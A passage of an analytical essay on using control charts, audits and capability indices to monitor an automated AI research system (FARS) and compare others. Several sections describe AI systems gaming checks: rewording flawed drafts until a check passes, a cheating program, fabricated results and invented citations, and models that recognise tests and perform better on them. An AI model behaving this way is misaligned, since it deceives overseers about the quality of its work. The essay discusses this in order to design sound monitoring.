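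Voting can make such misses more likely. If each judge independently has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a fault, a majority of five will notice it only 32 per cent of the time. Acting whenever at least one judge notices a fault would catch it 92 per cent of the time but would also produce more false alarms. To choose sensibly between the two rules, operators need to know how often the judges notice a fault, which they can estimate by planting errors.

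Automatic checks need similar tests. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose changing one assumption, constant or data item at a time and rerunning the check. If it still passes after a change that should matter, the check never used that item. They have tried their mathematical tools on an example with only two claims, so how well the method works at scale is unknown.

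### Check standards in the laboratory

Laboratories test their instruments with a check standard, an object they measure repeatedly, plotting the readings on a control chart. Because the object does not change, a lasting shift in the readings suggests a problem with the measurement. In *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, the statistician Churchill Eisenhart (1963) treated measurement as a production process whose products are numbers. He wrote that until the process is in statistical control, it "cannot be regarded in any logical sense as measuring anything at all".

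This standard is demanding for research reviewing. No one has shown that FARS's volunteers would have given the same paper similar scores at the start and the end of the review period, so a chart of their ratings would rely on an untested measuring instrument. Planted errors and old papers sent out for a second review could serve as check standards for the reviewers, and studies with known answers could serve as check standards for the research system.

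Eisenhart also separated precision (how closely repeated measurements agree with one another) from accuracy (how closely they agree with the truth). Re-running a paper's code tests only precision, so a known answer is needed to test accuracy. For example, DeepScientist's cheating program reproduced its score of 0.697.

A substitute measurement can replace latent quality on a control chart if it changes when latent quality changes, does so on every topic in the stream, and keeps doing so once people or AI systems have a reason to improve the measured value.

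### Good citations and weak experiments

A single check can mislead. AI Scientist-v2 invented none of its 159 references, but fewer than half of its scores were reproducible and the automated reviewer accepted none of its papers. Ranking the four systems other than ScientistOne by citations alone would almost reverse their ranking on score reproducibility. The two with the fewest invented references had the worst record on reproducibility, and DeepScientist, which had the most invented references, had the best.

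The names of checks can encourage this mistake. In 1879 Albert Michelson applied "temperature corrections" to his measurements of the speed of light, but the results still varied with temperature. Eisenhart explained that the corrections allowed for the expansion of the apparatus but not for humidity, which rose and fell with the temperature. Similarly, the "reference verification" check described by Meng and colleagues establishes that a source exists, but not that it supports the claim.

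It is unclear whether papers with cleaner files are better in other ways. In Meng and colleagues' study, the automated reviewer gave ScientistOne an average of 4.5 out of 10 and DeepScientist 2.5. But when Tang and colleagues applied a different automated reviewer to the systems' public papers, DeepScientist scored slightly higher, at 4.13 to ScientistOne's 4.00. The papers and the reviewers both differed, so neither comparison settles the question. In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how easily someone could trace and audit the work of FARS and three other systems from the files they deliver. They state that their comparison does not establish any general improvement in scientific reliability or quality.

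Differences between systems are also the wrong evidence for a control chart, which follows one system over time. A better test would be to run the checks on the 140 FARS papers that people reviewed and see whether the papers that fail also received lower ratings. Noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation. If a single rating has a reliability of about 0.3, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with it at only about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3), so a correlation of 0.3 would be fairly encouraging.

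Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to chart several checks separately and include at least one that re-runs the experiments.

### Known answers that are too easy

Questions with known answers are easiest to write in areas that people already understand well, which may not be where the system is most likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty update cuts a system's success rate from 98 to 96 per cent on easy questions and from 60 to 40 per cent on hard ones. In a set of 20 questions, the expected number of failures would rise from 8 to 12 if the questions were hard, but only from 0.4 to 0.8 if they were easy, and no chart could detect the smaller rise quickly.

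Chemists have the same difficulty. ASTM's *D6299-02*, a quality standard for testing laboratories, warns that accuracy on pure compounds or simple mixtures may not carry over to real samples. The usual solution is to choose check standards that resemble the ordinary work. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* says they must be of the same type as the items the laboratory measures and can be drawn at random from the workload.

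For an AI system, this would mean taking ordinary topics from its queue and paying people to work out the answers carefully. Another source would be results that human researchers have not yet published. Both become harder as the research becomes more advanced. A guide to control charts from NIST (2019) advises laboratories to calibrate a check standard with a better procedure than the one they are monitoring. No better procedure exists when an AI system works on questions that nobody else can answer reliably.

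The variety of topics is a further problem. Schuemie and colleagues could assume that the errors on their controls resembled those on their real questions because both used the same patients and drugs and differed only in the outcome, but the assumption still failed for bupropion. FARS covered far too many topics to have a separate set of controls for each. An operator could instead group the controls by type of experiment, such as comparing training methods or measuring how often a model refuses requests. The chart would then provide little information about types of work that had no controls.

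### Systems that learn the test

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. This can happen even if an AI system does not intend to cheat. Suppose that 30 per cent of a system's drafts have a serious flaw, and that an automatic check passes 95 per cent of sound drafts and 20 per cent of flawed ones. The check will pass 72.5 per cent of all drafts. If the system throws away the drafts that fail, only about 8 per cent of the rest will have a serious flaw. If it instead rewords each failed draft until it passes, without repairing the experiment, the pass rate will be 100 per cent, but 30 per cent of the papers will still be flawed.

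An operator should therefore plot the result of the first check, before any revision. Eigner and colleagues describe the same danger in mathematics, where an AI system that keeps revising its translation of a proof until Lean accepts it may end up proving a slightly different statement. They recommend fixing the list of claims before any check runs, so that the system cannot replace a hard claim with an easier one.

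Errors can also move to places that no check covers. ScientistOne corrects or deletes numerical claims that don't match its logs, but its rejected papers tended to exaggerate in words, such as by calling a result "near-optimal". On one problem, its three papers received overall scores of 1, 3 and 8. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences largely to whether the wording was restrained. Extending the check to cover wording would probably help for a while, but the operator would also need a check hidden from the system, like the benchmarks in Anthropic's study of automated alignment research.

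A model may also recognise a known-answer study and work more carefully on it than on its ordinary tasks. The chart would then show the system's best research rather than its usual research. Laboratories guard against this with what ASTM calls double blind submission, in which the analyst is not told that a sample is a check or what result to expect. It is harder to hide a test from a language model, which may notice that a question is unusually neat or that its files lack the clutter of a real project. Questions from the system's own queue are the hardest to recognise as tests, because they differ from its other work only in that someone has worked out the answer.

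The answer may even have been in the model's training data, in which case the error rate would fall without the system getting any better at research. NIST lists damage to the check standard as a possible cause of a lasting shift in its readings, and a leaked answer is damage of this kind. Negative controls from the medical literature are especially vulnerable, because a model can answer from its training that antidepressants don't cause ingrown nails, without analysing any data.

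Synthetic positive controls are better protected. The operator adds an effect to the records that no publication reports, such as an antidepressant doubling the rate of ingrown nails, so the system can find it only by analysing the records. The operator can also make a new set for each new model and compare the model's results on the new and old sets. If the system does much better on the old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably learned the answers, and the operator should remove the old questions from the chart.

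## What happens when the truth about a result arrives late

The result of a study with a known answer can be judged right or wrong as soon as the system finishes the study. Judging an ordinary paper may have to wait until another team repeats the experiment or tries to use the result. The verification delay is the time between producing a result and learning whether it was right. This adds to the detection delay, which is the time a chart needs after a change to collect enough judged results to signal.

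Long verification delays are common in other fields. Banks often learn that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer complains, and hospitals may wait months or years to find out whether a clinical prediction was right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this delay the blind period.

### 860 papers before the first verdict

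Suppose an independent team takes 90 days to replicate a FARS paper. FARS finishes a paper every 2.51 hours on average, so it would write about 860 papers before the first verdict arrived. With a delay of 30 days it would write about 290, and with a delay of a year about 3,500. The first FARS run lasted 17 days, so with a 90-day delay the run would have been over for ten weeks by the time anyone knew whether its first paper was right.

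A chart also needs a number of verdicts before it signals. Suppose that teams replicate every paper, that 27.9 per cent normally fail, and that a faulty update raises the failure rate to 40 per cent. The CUSUM described earlier needs 134 verdicts on average to detect this change. FARS writes 134 papers in 14 days, but the verdict on the last of them arrives 90 days later, on day 104. By then FARS has written about 990 papers since the update, and about 120 more of them are wrong than would have been at the old rate. With immediate verdicts, there would have been only 16 extra wrong papers.

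In general, if the verification delay is *V* days, the system writes *r* papers a day and the chart needs *N* verdicts, then

days until the signal = V + N/r

papers written by then = rV + N

Producing papers faster shortens the wait for data, N/r, but increases the number of unverified papers, rV. The table shows the effect of running FARS ten times slower or faster.

| Speed | Unverified papers at any time | Days until the signal | Papers written by then | Extra wrong papers |
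|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times slower | 86 | 230 | 220 | 27 |
| FARS's actual pace | 860 | 104 | 990 | 120 |
| Ten times faster | 8,600 | 91 | 8,700 | 1,060 |

At ten times FARS's actual pace, the signal comes less than two weeks earlier, but the damage is almost nine times as great.

Other work may already rely on the unverified papers. If a new project relies on two earlier results, each with an independent 27.9 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 48 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. After the faulty update, the chance is 64 per cent. When a verdict finally shows that a paper was wrong, the operator also has to find every project that used it, which is possible only if there is a record of the results each project relied on. By then, an operator who always switches to the leading model would probably have replaced the one that wrote the paper.

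### Charts of time to failure

Hospitals face the same problem when they monitor surgery, because a patient who is alive today may still die of complications next week. The simplest solution is to wait for a fixed period and then record whether the patient survived. *The STRAND Chart* describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM that works this way and has become well known through data on British heart operations between 1992 and 1997. In that case, each patient's result was added to the chart only after 30 days.

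Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend this chart for monitoring surgeons. In their simulations, it detected changes in the rate of adverse events better than the variable life adjusted display, a widely used plot that also follows patients case by case. They warn that pooling results over time before assessing them can delay detection. Replication verdicts already arrive late, so an operator who collected them for three months before calculating a single failure rate would add to the delay.

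A yes-or-no result also discards information, since a death on day 2 counts the same as one on day 29. Survival charts use the time to failure instead. If a patient is still alive when follow-up ends, the analyst knows only that the survival time is longer than the follow-up, and the time is called right-censored. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* explains how one such chart, by Sego and colleagues, combines observed and right-censored times and adjusts for each patient's age, sex and other illnesses.

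Sego's chart still requires waiting until follow-up ends. According to *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), Biswas and Kalbfleisch removed this wait in 2008 with a CUSUM that analysts can update continuously. They tried it on records from transplant centres, according to the review in *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a constant hazard, which is the rate at which items that have not yet failed do so. Let the hazard be λ₀ per day normally and λ₁ after the change. A paper survives to age *t* with probability e^(−λt), and the probability density of failing at exactly that age is λe^(−λt). The scores are log-likelihood ratios, as in the CUSUM for flagged papers:

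score of a paper that failed at age t = ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)t

score of a paper that has survived to age t = −(λ₁ − λ₀)t

Every failure therefore adds a fixed amount to the sum, and every day that a paper survives takes a little away. For FARS, a hazard of 0.00363 a day gives a failure rate of 27.9 per cent within 90 days, and a hazard of 0.00568 gives 40 per cent. The scores are then:

| What is known about the paper | Score |
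|---|---|
| Failed on day 10 | +0.425 |
| Failed on day 80 | +0.282 |
| No failure after 30 days | −0.061 |
| No failure after 90 days | −0.184 |

The last score is the same as a clean paper's in the earlier CUSUM, but the survival chart also uses the failures and survivals of papers less than 90 days old. By a rough calculation, it would accumulate as much evidence about the faulty update in 46 days as the ordinary CUSUM would in 104. FARS would have written about 440 papers in 46 days, including 53 extra wrong ones, compared with about 990 papers and 120 extra wrong ones in 104 days.

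This advantage depends on failures coming to light steadily over the 90 days. If every replication took exactly 90 days and revealed nothing until the end, a paper that had survived for 80 days would provide no evidence, and the survival chart would be no faster. In surgery, people notice when a patient dies, whereas a wrong paper can survive for years because nobody has tested it. An operator should therefore start the clock when a team begins a replication, not when the system finishes the paper.

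Teams may also abandon a replication before reaching a verdict, perhaps because a newer method has made the paper irrelevant. Similarly, some patients with artificial hips die before the implant could fail. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor, 2019) handles this by modelling the time to a repeat operation and the time to death together. An abandoned replication should at least stop counting in the paper's favour on the day the team gives up. If teams tend to abandon replications that are going badly, the operator also has to model why they stop.

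Most of these charts also require the analyst to specify in advance how much the failure rate will rise. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) point out in *CGR-CUSUM* that a wrong choice can cause false alerts, and they propose a chart that does not need this setting. Their chart would suit a research system because its operators have little idea how much the next fault will raise the failure rate.

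### Correcting a fast score with slow verdicts

An operator who cannot wait for verdicts could chart a fast proxy, such as an automated reviewer's opinion, and use the verdicts to correct it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a method of this kind. In its simplest form, the estimate is

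error rate according to the proxy + (true error rate − proxy's error rate on the checked items)

Suppose an automated reviewer flags 28 per cent of 400 papers as wrong. People check another 40 papers and find 12 wrong. The reviewer flagged 10 of those 12 and no correct papers, so it understated the error rate by two papers in 40, or 5 percentage points. Adding this to the 28 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 33 per cent. The standard error is about 4 points, compared with 7 if the operator used only the 40 checked papers. The improvement depends on how well the reviewer agrees with the checks, so the full method includes a weight that reduces the reviewer's influence when agreement is poor.

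Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of their method ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user chooses, however bad the proxy is. They tested the method on image classification, on a language model with another model as its judge, and on a telecommunications task. It detected problems sooner than methods that used only true labels or only proxy labels.

The method is awkward for a research stream for two reasons. It monitors the average error rate since the start, so a long good record dilutes a recent change. If the rate rose from 27.9 to 40 per cent after 100 batches of papers, the average would take another 71 batches to rise by 5 points. The method also assumes that some true labels are available for every batch, so it handles scarce verdicts but not late ones. With a 90-day delay, the operator would have to correct today's scores using the reviewer's mistakes on papers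 from three months ago. If a new model had since learned to write more convincing papers, the correction would be too small.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) includes each new item in the error rate as an estimated probability of being wrong, then replaces the estimate with the true verdict when it arrives. Suppose four of the last ten papers have verdicts, one of them bad, and the other six each have an estimated 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The error rate is (1 + 6 × 0.3)/10, or 28 per cent. If two more verdicts arrive and both are bad, it becomes (3 + 4 × 0.3)/10, or 42 per cent.

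This works under three conditions:

- The probabilities have to be well calibrated, so that about 30 per cent of the papers given a 30 per cent chance of being wrong really are wrong.
- The delay has to be short compared with the stretch of papers on the chart. A chart of FARS's latest 200 papers covers only 21 days, so with a 90-day delay every paper would leave the chart before its verdict arrived. The chart would then show nothing but estimates.
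- The delay must not depend on the verdict. A team might find a fatal bug in a week but need all 90 days to confirm a sound result, in which case nearly all the early verdicts would be bad.

Prati and de Faria tested the method on simulated streams and on real data, including card fraud. On some of the real data, it recovered the share of true cases that a model catches but only partly corrected the other measures.

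Estimates of this kind are least reliable when an operator most needs them. Solozobov explains that when the relationship between the inputs and the right answers changes, a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy, and estimates based on that confidence tend to be too favourable. He ran an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. His combined proxies detected every change that affected the recorded features of the transactions, but missed the change that altered only the relationship between those features and fraud.

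A research system could fail in the same way if its papers kept the same topics, length and style but were wrong more often. The operator should plot the verdicts on a separate chart as they arrive, along with the gap between the verdicts and the proxy. A widening gap would show that the proxy chart had become misleading, but only after the verification delay.

### Random audits

Few operators could replicate every paper, but they could replicate a random sample. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use random samples to calculate an upper bound on a deployed model's current error rate. The bound is anytime-valid, meaning the chance that it is ever too low stays below a chosen level, even if someone checks it after each new label and decides when to stop. If the bound exceeds a safety threshold, the system hands cases to people and may return to an earlier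 version of the model.

For a single look at the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives an idea of how many audits this takes. The upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the error rate in the sample plus

√(ln 20 / 2n)

where *n* is the number of audited papers. If 28 of 100 papers are wrong, the bound is 40 per cent. Four hundred audits with the same error rate would bring it down to 34 per cent. An anytime-valid bound is wider because it has to hold at every look.

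Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no safety violations in tests on medical images, pictures in varying styles and synthetic data. Their theorem assumes that the audited items are a uniform random sample of a recent window, and in their set-up the labels arrive immediately or after a short, fixed delay. With a 90-day delay, the bound would still be valid for the window the papers came from, but that window would be three months old. Applying the bound to today's papers means assuming that the process has been stable since then.

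Auditing only some of the papers has its own cost, which Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, worked out for labels that are scarce but arrive immediately. If an operator audits one paper in 100, a fault that begins just after an audit goes unseen for the next 99 papers. Cao proves that no rule for choosing audits from earlier verdicts can avoid this cost when audits are rare. If *b* is the share of items audited before the change, the worst-case delay is at least about

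(log A)/h + 1/b

where *A* sets how rare false alarms must be, and *h* measures how far the new error rate is from the safety threshold. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if every item were labelled, and the second is the wait for the next audit. Auditing one FARS paper in twenty would add up to 20 papers, or about two days.

Doing extra audits when the inputs visibly change can shorten the wait. But such a change is a poor guide to whether anything is wrong. Cao took a model that predicts incomes in California and applied it to Washington, DC, and to South Dakota, where the inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota. A harmless change can also trigger audits of nearly everything, which would be a serious problem for a system like FARS, whose topics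 keep changing.

Late verdicts make it much less useful to increase audits in response to bad ones. Suppose the operator audits one FARS paper in ten. The CUSUM's 134 audited papers would take 140 days to accumulate, and with the 90-day verification delay the signal would come after about 230 days. If the operator ordered extra audits after the first bad verdicts, the signal would come after 180 days at the earliest, because the first verdicts and the extra audits would each take 90 days. Auditing one paper in five from the beginning would produce the signal after about 160 days.

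### Papers that people choose to check

Random audits are expensive, so an operator may rely instead on the checking that happens anyway. That checking covers a selected sample of papers, which may have a very different error rate from the rest. People test a result when they want to build on it, and they ignore most others. The FARS reviewers also chose which papers to review.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers in each of two periods. In each period, people build on the 100 most convincing papers and so find out whether those papers are right. The other 900 are much worse in the second period than in the first.

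| | Papers | Wrong in the first period | Wrong in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build on them | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Nobody builds on them | 900 | 270 (30%) | 450 (50%) |
| All papers | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 460 (46%) |

A chart of the verified papers would show a steady error rate of 10 per cent, while the rate for all papers rose from 28 to 46 per cent. More verdicts of the same kind would make the 10 per cent figure more precise but no closer to the rate for all papers. A random audit of 100 papers in each period would find about 28 wrong papers in the first and about 46 in the second, each with a standard error of about 5 papers, so it would detect a change of this size in most cases.

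The FARS reviews show how strong such selection can be. Reviewers raised an integrity flag in 16.7 per cent of all reviews, but the rate was 43.5 per cent among reviews that gave a paper 0 and 2.0 per cent among those that gave it 6, the highest rating anyone awarded. Someone who read only the reviews that gave a 6 would conclude that integrity problems were rare. The gap between the rates exists partly because the same person gave both the rating and the flag, and finding invented results is a good reason to give a paper 0.

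Selection can also make a system look worse than it is if, for example, people mainly check results that seem suspicious. Prati and de Faria show that random auditing avoids both errors because the choice of items doesn't depend on their content or on the model's output. The operator should draw papers at random as soon as the system finishes them, before anyone has formed an opinion of them. The auditors must then complete every replication they start or report it as missing, since dropping the difficult ones would bias the sample again.

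The verdicts that people produce for their own reasons are still useful if the operator weights them correctly. In the first period of the example, the operator could use the 100 papers that people checked anyway and audit a random 100 of the other 900. Each randomly audited paper represents nine papers, so the estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30%, or 28%. Nobody can check a correction for selection without auditing some of the ignored papers, as Prati and de Faria point out for a bank that sees outcomes only for the customers it accepts.

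### Claims without a verdict

Some papers will never receive a verdict because the answer isn't worth the resources needed to test them. The operator should leave these blank on the chart instead of counting them as correct. Prati and de Faria's method similarly reports no value for a category with no verified cases.

Claims that only harm would disprove, such as the alignment claims about future models discussed earlier, are harder to handle. Random selection does not help, because nobody could responsibly deploy the models to test a random sample of these claims.

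A record without disasters would also be weak evidence of safety. After 50 deployments without a catastrophe, the probability of one could still be as high as 5.8 per cent per deployment, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe. Both figures hold only if every deployment carries the same risk, but each new model would be more capable than the last.

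Nobody can draw a useful chart of outcomes for claims about future models. An operator can still chart the parts of the work that people can check, such as whether experiments on today's models reproduce, but that chart cannot show how often conclusions about future models based on those experiments turn out to be wrong.

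## Process capability: a stable process may still be a poor one

A control chart compares a process only with its own past, so most of a system's papers could be too poor to use even if every verdict arrived on time and the chart never signalled. Capability is how well a stable process meets the user's specification limits.

### Two indices for a lathe

Engineers usually express capability with two ratios. Let USL and LSL be the upper and lower specification limits, μ the process mean and σ its standard deviation. Then

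Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

Cp compares the range the user allows with six standard deviations, the width that contains 99.73 per cent of a normally distributed process's output. Cpk uses the distance from the mean to the nearer limit of the allowed range, so it also falls when the process is off centre.

The customer in the earlier example accepted shafts between 9.90 and 10.10 millimetres. The better lathe, with control limits of 9.97 and 10.03, has a standard deviation of 0.01, so both indices are 3.33. The older lathe has a standard deviation of 0.05, so both indices are 0.67, and about 4.6 per cent of its shafts fall outside the specification.

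A third lathe has a standard deviation of 0.02 but is set to 10.06 instead of 10.00. Its Cp is 1.67, but its Cpk is only 0.67, and about 2.3 per cent of its shafts are too wide. Correcting the setting would raise Cpk to 1.67 and cut the rejects to less than one in a million. The older lathe is harder to fix because its problem is the spread. A common guideline for an established process is an index of at least 1.33, which means the nearer limit is at least four standard deviations from the mean.

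These indices are meaningful only if the process is stable. Suppose the third lathe runs at 10.00 all morning, then a tool chips at noon and it runs at 10.08 all afternoon, for a daily average of 10.04. Estimating the standard deviation from moving ranges gives about 0.02 and a Cpk of 1.0, which predicts roughly one oversized shaft in 740. Using the ordinary standard deviation of the whole day gives 0.045 and a Cpk of 0.45, which predicts 9 per cent. Almost none of the morning's shafts were oversized, but 16 per cent of the afternoon's were. Neither index predicts tomorrow's output, which depends on whether someone replaces the tool.

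### FARS against the acceptance mark

A review score has a lower limit but no upper one, since nobody rejects a paper for being too good. Only the second half of Cpk applies. The 282 reviews of FARS papers gave an average rating of 3.17 with a standard deviation of about 1.75, and the acceptance mark is 6. The index is therefore

(3.17 − 6) / (3 × 1.75) = −0.54

The capability index is negative because the average falls short of the limit. If FARS were stable, which nobody has shown, most of its papers would continue to fall short, and a control chart would give no reason to intervene.

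With no special cause to remove, the developers would have to change the system. They could start with its experiments. By Tang and colleagues' count, 92.9 per cent of reviews criticised the experiments, including all 50 that gave a 6. The two most common complaints, each in 46.8 per cent of reviews, were that the tests covered too few datasets or domains and that the results might not carry over to other settings. Some of these complaints follow from the developers' decision to have FARS write short, focused papers.

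The exact value of −0.54 deserves little weight. Reviewers used only four levels of the scale, so the ratings are far from normal. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put about 5 per cent of ratings at 6 or above, but 17.7 per cent of the actual ratings were 6. The limit of 6 is also a convention, borrowed from a conference that has to choose between submissions. The index would be −0.16 with a limit of 4, which 48.9 per cent of ratings would meet, and +0.22 with a limit of 2, which 91.8 per cent would meet.

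Disagreement between reviewers also affects the result, because when a process averages below the limit, random errors in the scores lift some papers over it. Of the 95 papers with two or more reviews, only 2 averaged 6, which required every reviewer to give a 6. Those 95 papers received 36 sixes in 237 reviews. If reviewers had given the sixes at random, between one and two papers would have received only sixes, so two is about what chance alone would produce.

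### Limits that a user of research might set

A shaft's tolerance limits come from the bearing it has to fit. Research has no equivalent source of limits. *Quality management in research* (2026) observes that research has neither recognised quality standards nor certification procedures.

Biomedical researchers have tried to fill the gap by starting from what users need. *Introduction to the EQIPD quality system* (Bespalov, Bernard and colleagues, 2021) defines the quality of research as the extent to which the data are fit for their intended use. Scientists, funders, patients and publishers may all help decide what counts as fit. *Effizientere Ressourcennutzung in Forschungslaboratorien durch Qualitätsmanagement* (Sohns and Kleymann-Hilmes, 2025) treats other researchers, industry and policymakers as the customers of new knowledge. On this view, a FARS paper rated 4 might be good enough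 for an engineer looking for a method to try next, but not for someone who planned to cite the result as established.

Other limits can apply to papers on any topic. For example, the EQIPD system's 18 core requirements include that researchers can trace reported outcomes to experimental data and that they disclose every repetition of an experiment, whatever the outcome. A paper either meets such a requirement or doesn't, and nobody has to judge how interesting the paper is.

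Human laboratories don't always do well by this kind of standard. Sohns and Kleymann-Hilmes, who work at Germany's public health institute, checked five biomedical research teams against a catalogue of requirements they had helped develop. On average, the teams met 50.9 per cent of the requirements, even though the head of each laboratory had picked the publication the check started from. Five teams are too few to represent biomedical research, but given their scores, a limit strict enough to fail FARS might also fail many people.

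### How many clean papers prove a low error rate

For a pass-or-fail characteristic, capability is the long-run failure rate, which the operator compares with the highest rate the user will accept. FARS had 27.9 per cent of its reviewed papers flagged and would exceed any strict limit, but capability is harder to judge for a system that has not yet failed.

Suppose each output fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

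(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean papers, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean papers, the same as the number of deployments without a catastrophe in the previous section.

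FARS would need 314 days and about $3.4 million to write 3,000 papers, not counting the time and cost of checking them. In the seven weeks that a model typically stays in the lead, FARS would write 470. If all 470 were clean, the upper bound on the defect rate would be about one in 157, and the count would start again with the next model.

Even a system that meets the target may fail to demonstrate it. If the true failure rate were one in 2,000, comfortably within the target, the system would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 papers without a failure. One failure raises the number of papers required to about 4,700.

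The rule of three also assumes that the checkers catch every failure. If they catch 70 per cent, the operator needs about 4,300 papers with no failures found, rather than 3,000, to support an upper bound of 0.1 per cent. Dependence between papers has a larger effect. In the extreme case where a fault in a shared tool spoils either all of a batch of twenty papers or none, 3,000 papers amount to only 150 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 2 per cent.

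### Errors that are rare and severe

A count of failures gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a fabricated result. The table weights three kinds of error that FARS reviewers described and a fourth, severe kind that nobody has seen. The harm figures and the frequency of the severe error are invented. Each of the other frequencies is the share of reviews that mentioned the error, used as an estimate of the share of papers that had it.

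| Kind of error | Frequency | Harm from each error | Average harm per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty language or reasoning | 11.0% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Invented citations | 5.7% | 5 | 0.28 |
| Fabricated results | 7.4% | 100 | 7.4 |
| A severe error | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

An operator who worked through the errors in order of frequency would start with faulty language, which is the most common error but does the least harm.

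The severe error accounts for 93 per cent of the expected harm, but a run of 166 papers has a 98 per cent chance of containing none. If it contained none, a chart of average harm would show about 8 units per paper, when the true expectation was 108. Weighting errors by severity ranks priorities correctly, but it can't provide evidence about an error that hasn't occurred.

Weighting errors by harm also changes the target. If the user will tolerate an average harm of one unit per paper from each kind of error, no more than one paper in 100 can contain fabricated results, and no more than one in a million can contain severe errors. About 300 clean papers would support the limit for fabrication. Supporting the limit for severe errors would require about three million clean papers, which would take some 860 years to produce at FARS's pace.

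An operator might instead estimate the rate of severe errors by measuring the more common steps that lead to them. If one paper in 50 contains a dangerous flaw and reviewers miss one such flaw in 20, then one paper in 1,000 passes review with a dangerous flaw. The operator could roughly estimate both rates from a few hundred papers and some planted errors. But if the system's worst flaws are harder to see than the planted ones, the true rate of dangerously flawed papers passing review could be close to one in 50.

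### Whether research should vary less

Manufacturers raise capability mostly by reducing variation, but this helps only when the average is already on the right side of the limit. FARS's average rating is 3.17, below the limit of 6, so less variation would make FARS worse. Halving the spread of its ratings without changing the average would move the index from −0.54 to −1.08. If the ratings were normally distributed, the share reaching 6 would fall from about 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

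A more general argument for variation is that much of the value of research comes from its best results, whereas a factory can't make up for a bad shaft with an unusually good one. If one system's papers have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 papers from the first system will have a quality of about 7.5, and the best of 100 from the second about 9.

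Readers still have to identify the best paper. If they rely on scores with a reliability of 0.3, the two systems' top-rated papers will be worth only about 6.4 and 6.7 on average, and most of the erratic system's advantage disappears. Good papers may also be harder to recognise than bad ones. FARS reviewers reported an average confidence of 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a paper 0, but 3.46 when they gave it 6.

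In *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management* (2003), the management scholars Mary Benner and Michael Tushman made the best-known argument against extending process control to innovation. They accepted that process control benefits organisations in stable conditions, but held that it is fundamentally inconsistent with anything more than incremental innovation. They argued that techniques that standardise work favour improvements to what a firm already does, because those improvements bring benefits sooner and are easier to measure.

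Their main evidence comes from patents in the photography and paint industries between 1980 and 1999. They compared each firm's patents with its certifications under ISO 9000, a standard that requires outside auditors to confirm that a firm follows documented procedures. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that as photography firms gained certifications, they took out significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm. The effect in paint was similar but weaker. In photography, even moderately exploratory patents became less common, while patents that drew at least 80 per cent of their knowledge from the firm's earlier work became more common.

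Firms chose whether to seek ISO 9000 certification, so the two trends may share a cause, such as managers returning to familiar products as digital cameras approached. ISO 9000 also differs from a control chart. Benner and Tushman (2015), in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award*, add that Motorola and 3M struggled to innovate after adopting Six Sigma, a programme for reducing defects, but they make no causal claim about either company.

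*Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* (Adler, Benner and colleagues, 2009) includes contributions from both sides. In it, Tushman and Benner cite a natural experiment by Tilcsik in which chance decided which industrial engineers received ISO 9000 training. The trained engineers became more efficient and less creative, particularly on uncertain tasks, and the effects were stable over three years. This is better evidence of cause and effect, although Tilcsik attributed the loss of creativity partly to weaker motivation, which may have no counterpart in an AI system.

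Benner gives the example of a firm that sets out to improve its patenting process and judges success by the number of patents. It may get more patents, each less inventive than before. FARS already screens its ideas in a way comparable to this selection by measurable results. One agent tries to eliminate weak directions early, another decides whether a proposal is good enough, and every experiment must fit a fixed computing budget and need no human annotation. If the developers tuned this screen to raise the average review score, it might also remove unusual ideas that occasionally turn out well. Reviewers praised a paper's novelty in 54.0 per cent of the reviews that gave a 6, compared with 21.5 per cent of those that gave a 0 or a 2.

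### The defence of disciplined research

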